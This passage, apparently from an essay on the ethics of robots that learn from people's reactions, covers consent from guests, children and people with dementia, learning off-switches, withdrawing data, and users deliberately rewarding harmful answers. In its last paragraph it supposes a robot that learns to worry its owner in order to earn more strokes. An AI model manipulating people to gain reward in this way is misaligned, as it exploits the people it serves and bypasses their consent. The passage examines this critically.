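Telling users that their ratings train the system can also invite abuse, since they could reward harmful answers on purpose. Secrecy would be a poor defence, though, because those who want to abuse the system are the most likely to find out how it works.

Agreement at the time of purchase doesn't cover everyone a home robot learns from. Guests and children will stroke it too, and so may a person with dementia who can't follow an explanation of how it learns. A button that switches learning off, like the one Nexi's trainer had, would let a household decide when reactions count, and a light could show visitors whether learning is on. Withdrawing consent later is harder, because deleting a recording doesn't undo what the robot has learned from it unless the maker has kept an earlier copy of the software or can repeat the training without that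 person's data.

Permission to record a person's reactions also doesn't include permission to influence that person. An owner who is happy for their strokes to train the robot hasn't thereby agreed to let the robot worry them to get more strokes. Consent to that would be meaningful only if the maker told the owner which reactions the robot is rewarded for and what it has been found to do to get them.
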